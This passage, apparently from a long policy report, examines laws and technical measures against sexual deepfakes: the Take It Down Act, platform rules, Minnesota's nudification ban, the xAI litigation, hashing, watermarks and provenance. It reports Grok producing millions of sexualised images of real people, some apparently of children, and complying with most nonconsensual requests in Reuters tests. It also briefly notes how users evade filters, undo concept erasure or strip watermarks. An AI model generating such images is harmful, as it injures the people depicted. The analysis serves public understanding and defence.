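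The Act protects a platform from lawsuits for removing a picture that turns out to have been published lawfully, if the platform acted in good faith and the circumstances made unlawful publication apparent. It does not require the platform to tell the uploader or provide a way to object.

Ruiz cannot sue a platform for missing the deadline. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces it and can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. Under its general statute, the agency must show that the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unlawful.

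### The first months of enforcement

A week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Discord, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the new duty. On 19 May the agency opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report a platform that ignores a valid request or has no process for receiving one (FTC, 2026). According to the FTC's guide for businesses, people without an account must be able to use the process, and platforms should give every request a tracking number.

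The next day the agency sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. It told them they appeared to be violating the Act because they give victims no way to request removal, according to the FTC's press release. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reported that the agency did not name the companies publicly, and the FTC's template for the letters states that they are not a formal finding of a violation. The removal section, Section 3, is poorly suited to these sites because a site could comply by adding a complaint form and acting on the requests it receives, and still go on making forgeries.

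Violations should be easy to prove. The law firm Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down* points out that the FTC can check whether a platform has posted the required notice, and that one complaint showing a valid request and a picture still online is enough. Yet by early December 2026 the agency does not appear to have brought a case against any platform under the Act or published the number of complaints it has received. In September it was still explaining to the public how to file a complaint, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

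Other authorities have moved faster. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, for distributing sexual forgeries, according to the campaign group NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026). Seizing a domain can take thousands of pictures offline at once, without anyone having to request their removal. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued X's parent company over sexual images on the platform, according to the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*.

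Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 audit since the duty began. The nearest thing, Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, reviewed the complaint forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May, but did not test whether any of them removed anything. It found some reporting mechanism on all of them except Apple's App Store. X, which had ignored the nudity reports in 2024, now had a menu option that named the Act. Snapchat's app had no option that mentioned deepfakes, and Bluesky accepted reports only from people with an account.

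Finding the right form can also be hard. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, who found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms down the search results. Some of those services do not specialise in this kind of abuse. Frightened people are also targets for fraud. According to an FTC (2026) press release, the agency sued the operator of one service in October, and a court temporarily halted its activities. The service allegedly misled victims of sexual blackmail into believing it would identify and stop their blackmailers.

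Even when reporting forms work, the victim has to find each copy, report it, check that it is gone and start again when it turns up on another site, as Li pointed out in Hindi's article. *Mapping the Burden*, a white paper from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, calls the existing reporting systems opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

### Finding the copies

Hash matching is meant to reduce that work. The best-known service for adults is StopNCII, which a British charity, SWGfL, runs. Ruiz would open its website and select the picture on her own phone. Software on the phone would calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, and send only that. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, among them Meta, TikTok and Reddit, which compare it with the pictures on their services. If one matches, the company can review and remove it. No stranger at StopNCII has to look at the picture. NCMEC's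 *Take It Down*, a similar service from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, handles pictures of people under 18. (It is older than the Act and separate from it.)

An ordinary file fingerprint would be useless here, because changing one pixel changes the whole fingerprint. For photographs, StopNCII uses PDQ, a perceptual hash that Meta made public in 2019. PDQ shrinks the picture to a 64 by 64 grid of grey values and breaks that grid down into broad patterns of light and dark. It keeps 256 numbers, each measuring how strongly one pattern is present. Numbers above the median become 1 and the rest become 0, so every picture becomes a string of 256 bits.

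The software compares two pictures by counting the bits on which they differ. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8. Meta suggested treating pictures as the same if they differ in 31 bits or fewer. That threshold is 12 standard deviations below the average for unrelated pictures, so false matches between them are very rare.

Suppose somebody saves the picture of Ruiz, shrinks it and posts it on another site. Shrinking hardly changes the broad pattern of light and dark, so the new hash might differ from the old one in ten bits, and the software finds the picture. Heavier editing can prevent a match. Li and colleagues note that people can easily alter a picture and get it past the filter when they upload it again.

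The software is even less likely to catch a newly generated variant. If the uploader runs the generator on the same portrait again, it starts from new random noise and may produce a different pose, another room and light from the other side. The software would not match this picture to the one already reported, although the abuse is the same for Ruiz. Companies could raise the limit of 31 bits to catch more variants. But a nudification tool often keeps the original background, face and posture, so a looser limit might also flag the clothed portrait on the council's website.

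The Act does not require platforms to go this far. Its duty covers "known identical copies", and Congress did not say whether a cropped or compressed copy is identical. The Act also does not clearly require a platform to stop the same picture from being posted again later. The FTC's guide only suggests that companies consider hashing images and sharing the hashes with StopNCII and NCMEC to prevent reposting. In the tests Li and colleagues ran before their audit, X did not remove a second copy of a reported picture even when the same account had posted both. Meta says it already uses hashing to remove known copies and block new ones.

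Hashing doesn't reach companies that don't take part. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three sites where users share sexual forgeries. It found no sign that any of them was taking the material down, although its data end in September 2025, before the removal duty began. Two of the sites held about 104,000 and 359,000 such posts, compared with 49,000 on MrDeepfakes. One of the two shows its deepfake section only to registered users, so a victim who searches the web might never learn that she is in it. Posts there may also link to files stored elsewhere, so the video can stay online after a post is deleted. On the third site, 4chan, threads often disappear quickly, but independent archives keep copies, and a victim has to send a separate request to an archive she may never have heard of.

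### Fakes that the Act does not cover

The Act's removal duty covers only intimate images, so it would not help Ruiz with the yacht advertisement or the fake recording of her offering a builder a permit for cash. California tried to require platforms to remove election fakes, but a court struck down its law, AB 2655, under Section 230. For political and commercial fakes, Ruiz mostly depends on the platforms' own rules. The table compares four large platforms' published rules as of late 2025.

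| | Sexual fakes | Political fakes | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Bans them, along with most nudity | Usually labels them instead of removing them | Allows it |
| X | Bans them, but allows consensual nudity | May label or remove deceptive media likely to cause harm | Allows it unless it causes significant confusion |
| YouTube | Bans them, along with most nudity | Removes misleading fakes that risk serious harm; makers must disclose realistic AI content | Takes it into account when someone asks for removal |
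| TikTok | Bans them, along with most nudity | Bans fake endorsements by public figures; makers must label realistic AI content | Allows some artistic uses of public figures |

For sexual fakes, the main difference between X and TikTok is that X allows consensual pornography. Its moderators therefore have to decide whether the person in an image agreed to it, usually with only the complaint to go on. TikTok's moderators can delete a nude picture without knowing who is in it or whether they consented. Indicator found that TikTok's online form covers explicit deepfakes regardless of consent.

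Two cases decided in July 2024 by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions, show how a good rule can fail in practice. Both involved AI-generated nudes of famous women, one from India and one from the United States. Meta had removed the American picture from Facebook automatically because an earlier copy was already in its bank of banned images. When a user reported the Indian picture on Instagram, the system closed the report, and then the user's appeal, because nobody reviewed either within 48 hours. Meta took the picture down only after the Board chose the case. Meta said it had added the American picture to the bank because of news coverage, and the Board objected that most victims are not in the news.

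The Board has also shaped Meta's treatment of political fakes. In February 2024 it considered a video of Joe Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, which someone had edited to loop so that he seemed to be groping her. The Board agreed that the video did not break Meta's rule, which covered only AI-made videos of people saying words they had never said. But it called the rule incoherent and recommended labels for most altered media. Meta has since relied mainly on labels and no longer removes videos solely because they are manipulated.

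YouTube has gone furthest in searching for fakes that nobody has reported. In October 2025 it began offering likeness detection to members of its Partner Program, through which it shares advertising revenue with video makers. Members send YouTube a government ID and a short video of their face. The system then looks for that face in new uploads and lists possible fakes, which the member can ask YouTube to remove. Because it compares faces instead of whole pictures, it can catch newly generated variants that hash matching would miss. At launch, however, it didn't search for cloned voices, it sometimes listed members' genuine clips, and an ordinary schoolgirl could not sign up. To get this protection, people must also give Google a scan of their face.

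YouTube does not promise to remove every video a member reports. It considers whether the video is realistic, whether it is parody, and whether it shows a public figure doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a candidate. Ruiz would have a strong case for removing the recording under those criteria, but YouTube may first give the uploader 48 hours to respond. If she complained on the Saturday night before a Tuesday election, YouTube might not decide until the polls were about to open.

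### False complaints and over-removal

Civil-liberties critics agree that sexual forgeries should come down but object to how the Act does it. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the immunity for mistakes create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. The Act does not require proof of identity, so anyone can claim to be the person in a picture. A former boyfriend could have a sex worker's consensual videos removed by complaining in her name, and she would have no statutory right to object. Pfefferkorn also worries about the Act's effect on trans people and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too."

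A rough calculation shows why a careful company might remove nearly everything it is asked to. If only one in a thousand doubtful requests is genuine, and the company expects the maximum fine for every genuine one it ignores, then ignoring a doubtful request costs it about $53 on average. Paying a moderator to investigate may well cost more, while deleting one user's post costs almost nothing.

The audit of X, which supporters of the duty often cite, also supports the critics. All 25 copyright claims in it were unfounded, because the women who supposedly owned the pictures did not exist and US copyright law does not protect pictures generated entirely by software, but X accepted them. The researchers had good reason to make those claims, but a malicious complainant could have done the same.

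Supporters reply that taking a lawful nude picture offline for a week usually does little harm, while a forgery left up for a week may reach the victim's whole school. They add that platforms can refuse complaints about news articles or clothed caricatures, because the duty covers only valid requests about intimate images. Bond (2025), a former Justice Department official, argues in the memorandum *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* that the Act is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, as strict scrutiny requires. The removal section is less narrowly tailored than the criminal provision because it omits the conditions about public concern and harm.

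The critics are right that safeguards are missing, but Congress could add them fairly easily. It could require complainants to sign a statement under penalty of perjury that they are the person shown or act for that person, as copyright law already does for people who claim to represent an owner. It could also require platforms to tell the uploader promptly about a removal and allow an appeal to a human reviewer while the picture stays offline. Neither change would slow the first removal. Copying the copyright counter-notice would work less well, because it makes uploaders give their name and address and usually keeps the material down for at least ten business days.

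The calculation also assumes that the FTC catches every violation, and so far it has not publicly penalised anyone under the Act. A company that doubts it will be caught has much less reason to remove pictures, whether lawful or forged. Pfefferkorn expects uneven enforcement, in which platforms close to the administration, particularly X, face few consequences while more vulnerable companies try hard to look compliant. Cautious platforms would then remove too much while the worst sites ignored the Act. Advocates for victims told Axios that strong compliance would take court cases (*What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law*, 2026).

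### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 focuses more on platforms' systems than on individual complaints. Services that British people use must assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove such content swiftly once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to have a site blocked. In February 2026 the government said it would add a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images shared without consent.

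Ofcom's power is wider than the one Section 3 gives the FTC. Ofcom can act against a site that does too little to keep illegal images off it, while the FTC can act only if a platform lacks a clearly announced complaint process or fails to remove reported pictures and their known copies in time. Enforcing the rules against foreign sites is harder. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that Ofcom sent formal demands for information to 4chan and one of the other two forums they studied. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer. 4chan, which is based in the United States, refused to pay and challenged Ofcom's authority in an American court.

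The EU's Digital Services Act covers every kind of illegal content and sets no fixed deadline. Anyone can notify a platform, which must decide in a timely, diligent and objective way. Notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise, get priority. National law decides what is illegal, so a Danish right over one's likeness would fit the same procedure. The EU law also has the safeguards missing from the American Act. Platforms must give uploaders their reasons, let them appeal internally, and suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones.

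The EU rules also require platforms to publish figures, which should show whether they remove too much or too little, but so far the figures are too inconsistent to tell. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the companies' own reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions and found that the numbers of removals following a notice sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Snapchat and LinkedIn recorded far more in the database than in their reports, and Pinterest and YouTube recorded far fewer. The Take It Down Act does not require figures, so Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges companies to voluntarily include removal requests under the Act in their transparency reports.

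## The case for holding the makers of image tools responsible

In June 2024 Jessica Guistolise of Minnesota learned that a man she had trusted for more than 20 years had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and used AI to make pornographic pictures and videos of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. Nobody could show that he had shared the images, and Minnesota's law on sexual forgeries punished only sharing. Requiring platforms to remove such images would not have helped her either, because there was nothing online to report. In February 2026 Guistolise and two of the other women testified for a bill aimed at the tools used to make these images (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

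The main argument for holding toolmakers liable for fabricated images of real people is that they can stop many users at once. The police would have to find each user separately, usually after a victim has discovered the images by accident, while the company that runs the software handles every request and can refuse all requests for such images with one change. Legal economists say that liability should generally fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, and here that seems to be the toolmaker.

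The usual objection to holding toolmakers responsible is strong for software that does many things but weak for software that does only one. The objection is that most useful tools have bad uses, and the person who chooses the bad use should answer for it, just as the law doesn't hold a camera maker responsible for a voyeur.

### Sites built to undress people

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudification sites under California's law against unfair business practices. He argued that the sites broke the law by helping their customers make illegal images. By the middle of 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unreachable from California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. Several other operators were in countries where an American judgment is hard to enforce.

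In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI nudification apps, to stop it advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly got round its reviewers after it removed earlier advertisements. Alexios Mantzarlis, a researcher who tracks these tools, had found about 8,000 CrushAI advertisements on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of that year, and most of the app's visitors were coming from those platforms.

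Texas and California have passed laws aimed at the operators of nudification tools, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. California's law also covers companies that knowingly keep supplying services to such sites, which matters when the law can reach a site's web host but not its operator.

Few people defend nudification sites. The Minnesota brief cites one whose advertising slogan, "Undress Any Girl You Want", makes its purpose clear. The difficult cases concern general-purpose generators, one of which produced far more images than any nudification site is known to have produced.

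### Grok

On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that let people alter pictures on the site by describing the change to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users typed requests such as "put her in a bikini", The Journal reported, and Grok posted the result where the woman and her followers could see it. Musk reposted generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

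The New York Times (2026) examined about nine days of Grok's posts and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million, or 41 percent, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted in 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, which scales up to about three million. About 23,000 of the three million appeared to show children.

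The group's figure is higher partly because it includes men and anyone in underwear or swimwear. It also doesn't separate altered photos of real people from pictures Grok generated from text descriptions. Most of these images would not be sexual forgeries under the Take It Down Act, which doesn't cover bikinis. Even so, the scale is very different from anything on the specialist sites.

On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it said it had blocked all users from editing real people into revealing clothing. A day later, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the group's sample were still on X, and some images could still be opened at their direct URLs after X had removed the posts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

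The new restrictions did not work reliably. In the following weeks, Reuters reporters uploaded photos of themselves and colleagues and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused the same or nearly the same requests. The test was small, but it is the best evidence for holding toolmakers responsible, because it suggests that the companies differed in what they chose to do, not in what was technically possible.

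### What regulators and victims did about it

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, and both lifted the block within weeks. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and X announced its wider restriction two days later. The European Commission and Britain's data-protection regulator then opened their own investigations. The threat of an investigation seems to have changed X's behaviour faster than a verdict could. Before Ofcom can fine a company, it has to collect evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply. In response to a request made that January, it said it had issued no contravention notice to X or xAI.

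Ofcom's case is also limited, because the Online Safety Act regulates services where users share content. Ofcom could examine what Grok posted on X but said it could not investigate images that people made privately in the separate Grok app. Before the Grok episode, it had fined a nudification site for lacking robust age checks rather than for the nudification itself.

Victims have sued xAI directly. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued in New York in January 2026. She says Grok kept making sexualised pictures of her after she objected, including one based on a photo taken when she was 14. Her lawyers, from Carrie Goldberg's firm, call Grok a defective product. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there, so the first dispute was over which court should hear the case.

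The Minnesota brief lists other lawsuits. Five children have brought a class action in California, two Arkansas families have sued over images of daughters under 15, and a British member of parliament who had criticised Musk has sued over fakes that showed her being prepared for a sexual assault. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims.

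A plaintiff who calls the software a defective product can attack its design without showing that the company knew about any particular picture. She has to show that a safer design was feasible, and the fact that Grok's competitors refuse to make such images would help her. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted that a chatbot app could be a product for this purpose. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 blocks such suits.

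xAI says that the people who misuse Grok are to blame, and it has begun suing users whom it accuses of evading its safeguards, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its own figures make this hard to accept as a complete answer. For 2026 alone it reported suspending 50,000 accounts and sending 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which led to 244 arrests or at least preceded them.

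### Minnesota's ban

The bill that Guistolise supported, HF 1606, passed with one vote against it in the two chambers. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, whoever owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let a user nudify a picture, or do it for him. To nudify is to alter or generate a picture so that

- it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show; and
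- it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part is really theirs.

The law also bans advertising such a service. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times her losses, plus punitive damages and lawyers' fees. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The law doesn't apply if nudifying a picture with the software takes substantial technical or artistic skill, an exception meant to protect programs like Photoshop.

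The Act has no exception for consent and applies whether or not the company knew what its user was doing. It also makes no allowance for safeguards, so a company that blocks nearly every attempt is still liable for the ones it misses.

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July, and on 4 September he refused a longer-lasting preliminary injunction. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. A company seeking such an order has to show that it will suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, and Frank thought that xAI would have sued sooner if it had really feared this. xAI had also already changed Grok for users in Minnesota, which, according to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, entered into his assessment. He called the constitutional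 issues complex and left them for later, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* reported.

The ban was enforceable for two months. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit paused it during xAI's appeal in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The same court had held delay against Mary Franson in the election-law case, but she had waited much longer than xAI, so the two orders don't necessarily conflict. Courts usually grant such a pause only to a party with a fair chance of winning, but an order this short is weak evidence of how the court will rule. The US Justice Department also supports xAI and filed a statement in the case comparing the Minnesota law with federal laws against the same type of harm.

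### Whether the ban covers too much

xAI wants the courts to strike down the whole law as overbroad. To succeed it has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Minnesota defines intimate parts to include the groin, buttocks, inner thigh and breast, and does not say that the breast must be a woman's. xAI therefore argues that the law covers swimwear and shirtless men. One of its examples is a picture of Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois and the former New Jersey governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, as Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law* reported.

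The state replies that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because Grok is a tool and the law regulates what the tool can do. It also argues that xAI cannot speak for users who want to nudify people, because xAI's own rules forbid them to. It says that the realism requirement exempts satire, that anyone who wants an image of a shirtless politician can make it in Photoshop, and that a woman who wants a nude picture of herself can take one.

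The reply about satire is weaker than it looks. The legal test is whether viewers would believe the body part belongs to the person, not whether they would believe the scene took place. Nobody would think the two governors had really wrestled, but some people might well think the bellies and chests were theirs. By pointing to Photoshop, the state more or less admits that its law would stop Grok from making the same joke. The claim that the law ignores content is also hard to defend, since you can only tell whether a picture breaks it by looking at what the picture shows.

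Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, compares the ban, HF 1606, with Minnesota's older law on real intimate images. The state's supreme court upheld the older law in *Casillas* because it required intent and lack of consent, covered only private speech and had seven exemptions, including ones for medicine, journalism and research. HF 1606 has none of these features. Masnick considers Grok's bikini pictures deplorable but the statute plainly unconstitutional.

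The state's best point is that the law covers the Grok episode because its definition is broad. The state argues in its brief that a swimmer who poses in trunks has chosen to be seen that way, while a man photographed in a suit and then edited into trunks has not. A ban as narrow as the Take It Down Act would have allowed most of what Grok did in January. The state would lose little by adding a consent exception and an exemption for public affairs, and the law would then no longer cover most of xAI's examples. It is much less certain whether the definition could still include bikinis.

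### Liability without fault

According to Kosseff, the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can penalise it. The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller of stocking an obscene book without having to prove that he knew what was in it. The Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that a bookseller who can be punished for books he hasn't read will sell only those he has read, leaving the public with fewer books to buy.

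The worry with image tools is that companies will refuse far more than the law forbids. If people in Minnesota asked a generator for 10,000 forbidden pictures in a month and its filters stopped 99.9 percent of them, ten would get through and the company could owe up to $5 million. To stop every forbidden picture, it would have to block all edits of people, including those for swimwear catalogues and before-and-after pictures of mastectomies. xAI calculated that 100,000 images could cost a company $50 billion, according to TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*. Both sums are maximums, and a judge could set a much smaller penalty for a careful company, but the Act does not require this.

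The comparison with the bookseller is inexact because he could not read every book in his shop, while a company that runs a generator can have software inspect every picture before the user sees it. Minnesota argues that xAI plainly knows how to identify and count illegal uses. This is a good argument for a duty of reasonable care, but not for liability when a picture gets past good filters.

The state also relies on *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let film studios and record companies pursue the makers of file-sharing software because suing every user was impractical. But the Court held the software makers liable for promoting infringement, and kept its earlier rule that selling a product with substantial lawful uses is not enough to create liability. A similar rule for image tools would apply to sites that promise to undress any girl. It would apply to the maker of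 a general-purpose generator only if the company had encouraged such use, which Musk's bikini posts might help a plaintiff prove.

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to add to the EU's AI Act a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The text exempted systems with effective safety measures against such use. Minnesota left out roughly this exemption, which would leave courts to decide what counts as effective. In Britain, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said in January 2026 that the government would ban nudification apps through the Crime and Policing Bill, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. In *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*, Burton asked whether such a ban would cover systems like Grok that also do many other things.

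### What a toolmaker can do

A company that runs its own generator can filter both what users submit and what the generator produces. The first filter checks the user's request and the uploaded photo, but people get past it with euphemisms or by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps. The second checks the finished picture, so it doesn't depend on how the request was worded. For nudification, the company can also compare the two pictures to check whether a person who was dressed in the first is undressed in the second, but neither filter can determine whether that person consented.

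A developer can also limit what a model can draw by removing nude images from its training data. Stability AI did this for the second version of Stable Diffusion in 2022, but users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, and the company soon loosened the filter. The method is blunt because a model that has learned what naked bodies look like can make fake nudes even if it was never trained on any, so the developer has to remove nudity in art and medicine as well.

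Concept removal works on a model that is already trained. Let e(z) be the model's estimate of the noise in a picture z when there is no prompt, and e(z, c) its estimate when the prompt is a word c, such as "nudity". The difference e(z, c) − e(z) is the push that the word gives. In a method that Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, the developer retrains the model so that its new estimate for c comes close to

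e(z) − η · (e(z, c) − e(z)),

where η is a positive number that sets the strength. The word now pushes the picture away from nudity. The method changes how the model responds to the word without necessarily deleting what it knows, and later researchers have repeatedly found inputs that bring supposedly erased concepts back. Concept removal makes accidental nudity rarer and casual abuse harder, but a determined user can often undo it.

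A company can also check consent. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, a user who wanted to appear in videos first recorded a short clip of themselves and then chose who else could use their likeness. But Guistolise would never have registered with the tool that the man used, so a consent check protects someone like her only if the software blocks edits to images of anyone who hasn't signed up.

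xAI has told the court that it can switch off the relevant editing feature separately, which the state cites as proof that compliance is easy. For a company that runs its model on its own computers, that is probably right.

### Models that anyone can download

These safeguards don't work well once the model is on somebody else's computer. Several capable image generators are free to download, and a user who runs one at home can switch off its filters or retrain it. Retraining reverses concept removal and, with enough pictures, adds what the developer left out of the training data. The developer can't see what users do with their copies or recall them.

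In 2025 Will Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons that adapt a general image model to produce one particular person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96 percent of the add-ons depicted women. Civitai, the largest site for sharing such files, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. So there are still a few companies to press even where the toolmaker has lost control, but the ban does not affect files people had already saved.

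Minnesota's exemption for software that takes skill to use widens this gap. Setting up a model at home and adjusting it to one woman's face arguably takes the "substantial application" of skill that puts software outside the ban, so the law is strictest on the tools that are easiest to use. That is reasonable if most abusers are like the boys in Lancaster, or like a man who spends an evening altering his friends' holiday photos, since many of them would probably not bother with anything difficult. But the law offers little protection from people who run forums and take requests, and need only one working copy of the software.

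## The case for labelling synthetic images and proving real ones

Requiring a toolmaker to mark its pictures is less restrictive than requiring it to refuse to make them. The company could still produce pictures of shirtless governors and mock campaign advertisements, and anyone who doubted a picture could check where it came from. Supporters of labelling argue that forged speeches and cloned voices do most of their harm by deceiving people, so the law has to ban very little if viewers and courts can tell what is synthetic. A mark that only software can read also doesn't interfere with a joke, unlike the on-screen disclaimers that judges rejected in the election cases.

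Supporters also want a way to prove that genuine pictures are real. Suppose Dana Ruiz, the imaginary councillor, really had offered the builder a permit for cash. She could call a genuine recording of the offer a deepfake, and voters would need a way to tell that she was lying.

### Watermarks

SynthID, made by Google DeepMind, is a watermark. After the generator finishes a picture, a separate neural network slightly changes many of the pixels, in a pattern too faint to see. To check a picture, a second network scores how strongly the pattern is present, and the software reports a watermark if the score passes a threshold. The pattern also carries a short message, the payload, which can record such things as which model made the picture. Because the pattern is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot.

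Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, tested the version of the watermark that Google offers to partners. They marked 10,000 photographs and altered them in 30 common ways, including compression, cropping, colour shifts and overlaid text. With the threshold set to falsely flag about one unmarked picture in a thousand, the software found the watermark in 99.98 percent of the altered pictures, and in 99.72 percent when they applied every change at its harshest setting. The best rival's figures were 90.62 and 83.37 percent.

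Google was testing its own product, and it tested against ordinary editing, not deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification site run by European public broadcasters, found that SynthID failed to detect a Google-made image photographed on a screen. It also noted that people have published tools that they claim remove the watermark. Meta uses a different watermark, and Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's checker missed some of the company's own images after they were cropped.

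A positive result shows that a particular company's software processed the file. It doesn't show that the scene is false, since Google also marks pictures that its tools have only altered, such as a real photograph that somebody has brightened. A negative result shows much less, because an unmarked picture might be real, or might come from an older model, another company or a generator on somebody's home computer. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026), and OpenAI adopted SynthID that month. But OpenAI says its checker finds a signal only if its own tools processed the file and the signal has survived. In the code released with the first Stable Diffusion, users could switch off the watermark by removing one line.

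### Signed records

The main standard for provenance metadata, known as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the camera makers Sony and Nikon.

A program that follows the standard writes a statement about the file, for example that generative AI created it. It then calculates an exact fingerprint of the contents and signs the statement and fingerprint with a secret digital key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed, and can recalculate the fingerprint to see whether the file has changed since. If someone edits the picture in a program that also follows the standard, that program adds its own signed entry to the file's history.

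A valid signature therefore proves who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the record is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes an experiment with 500 watermarked AI images whose signed records labelled them as human edits. A checker that reads only the record would accept such an image as a person's work, while one that reads only the watermark would identify it as AI-generated.

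A missing provenance record proves almost nothing about an image's origin, because metadata is easy to lose. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that a video from OpenAI's Sora kept its credentials when saved with the download button but lost them when saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as". OpenAI now adds both metadata and a watermark to its images, because the metadata holds more detail and the watermark lasts longer.

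### Whether platforms show the labels

Most viewers will never upload a picture to a checker, so labelling works only if the platform reads the signal and displays it. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried credentials and posted it on eight platforms, all of which stripped the credentials. Only YouTube showed users a notice, but they had to click to open the description to see it, and it didn't mention AI.

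Indicator, a publication about online deception, has run larger tests. In the autumn of 2025 it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and reported that the platforms correctly labelled 169. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 items and published the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026). LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105.

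The second audit also contains the best evidence that the system can work. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), a summary by a standards body for the news industry. The technology evidently worked when the toolmaker attached the signal and the platform looked for it. But the people posting in these tests were not trying to hide anything.

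### Detectors for unmarked files

A detector needs no cooperation from whoever made the picture. Its developers train a neural network on many genuine and generated pictures to learn statistical differences between them, such as traces left when a generator's decoder turns the latent into pixels. The network gives a new picture a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags it as fake if the score passes a threshold. A positive result is a probability and doesn't identify the tool that made the picture. A negative result may only mean that the network wasn't trained on pictures from that generator.

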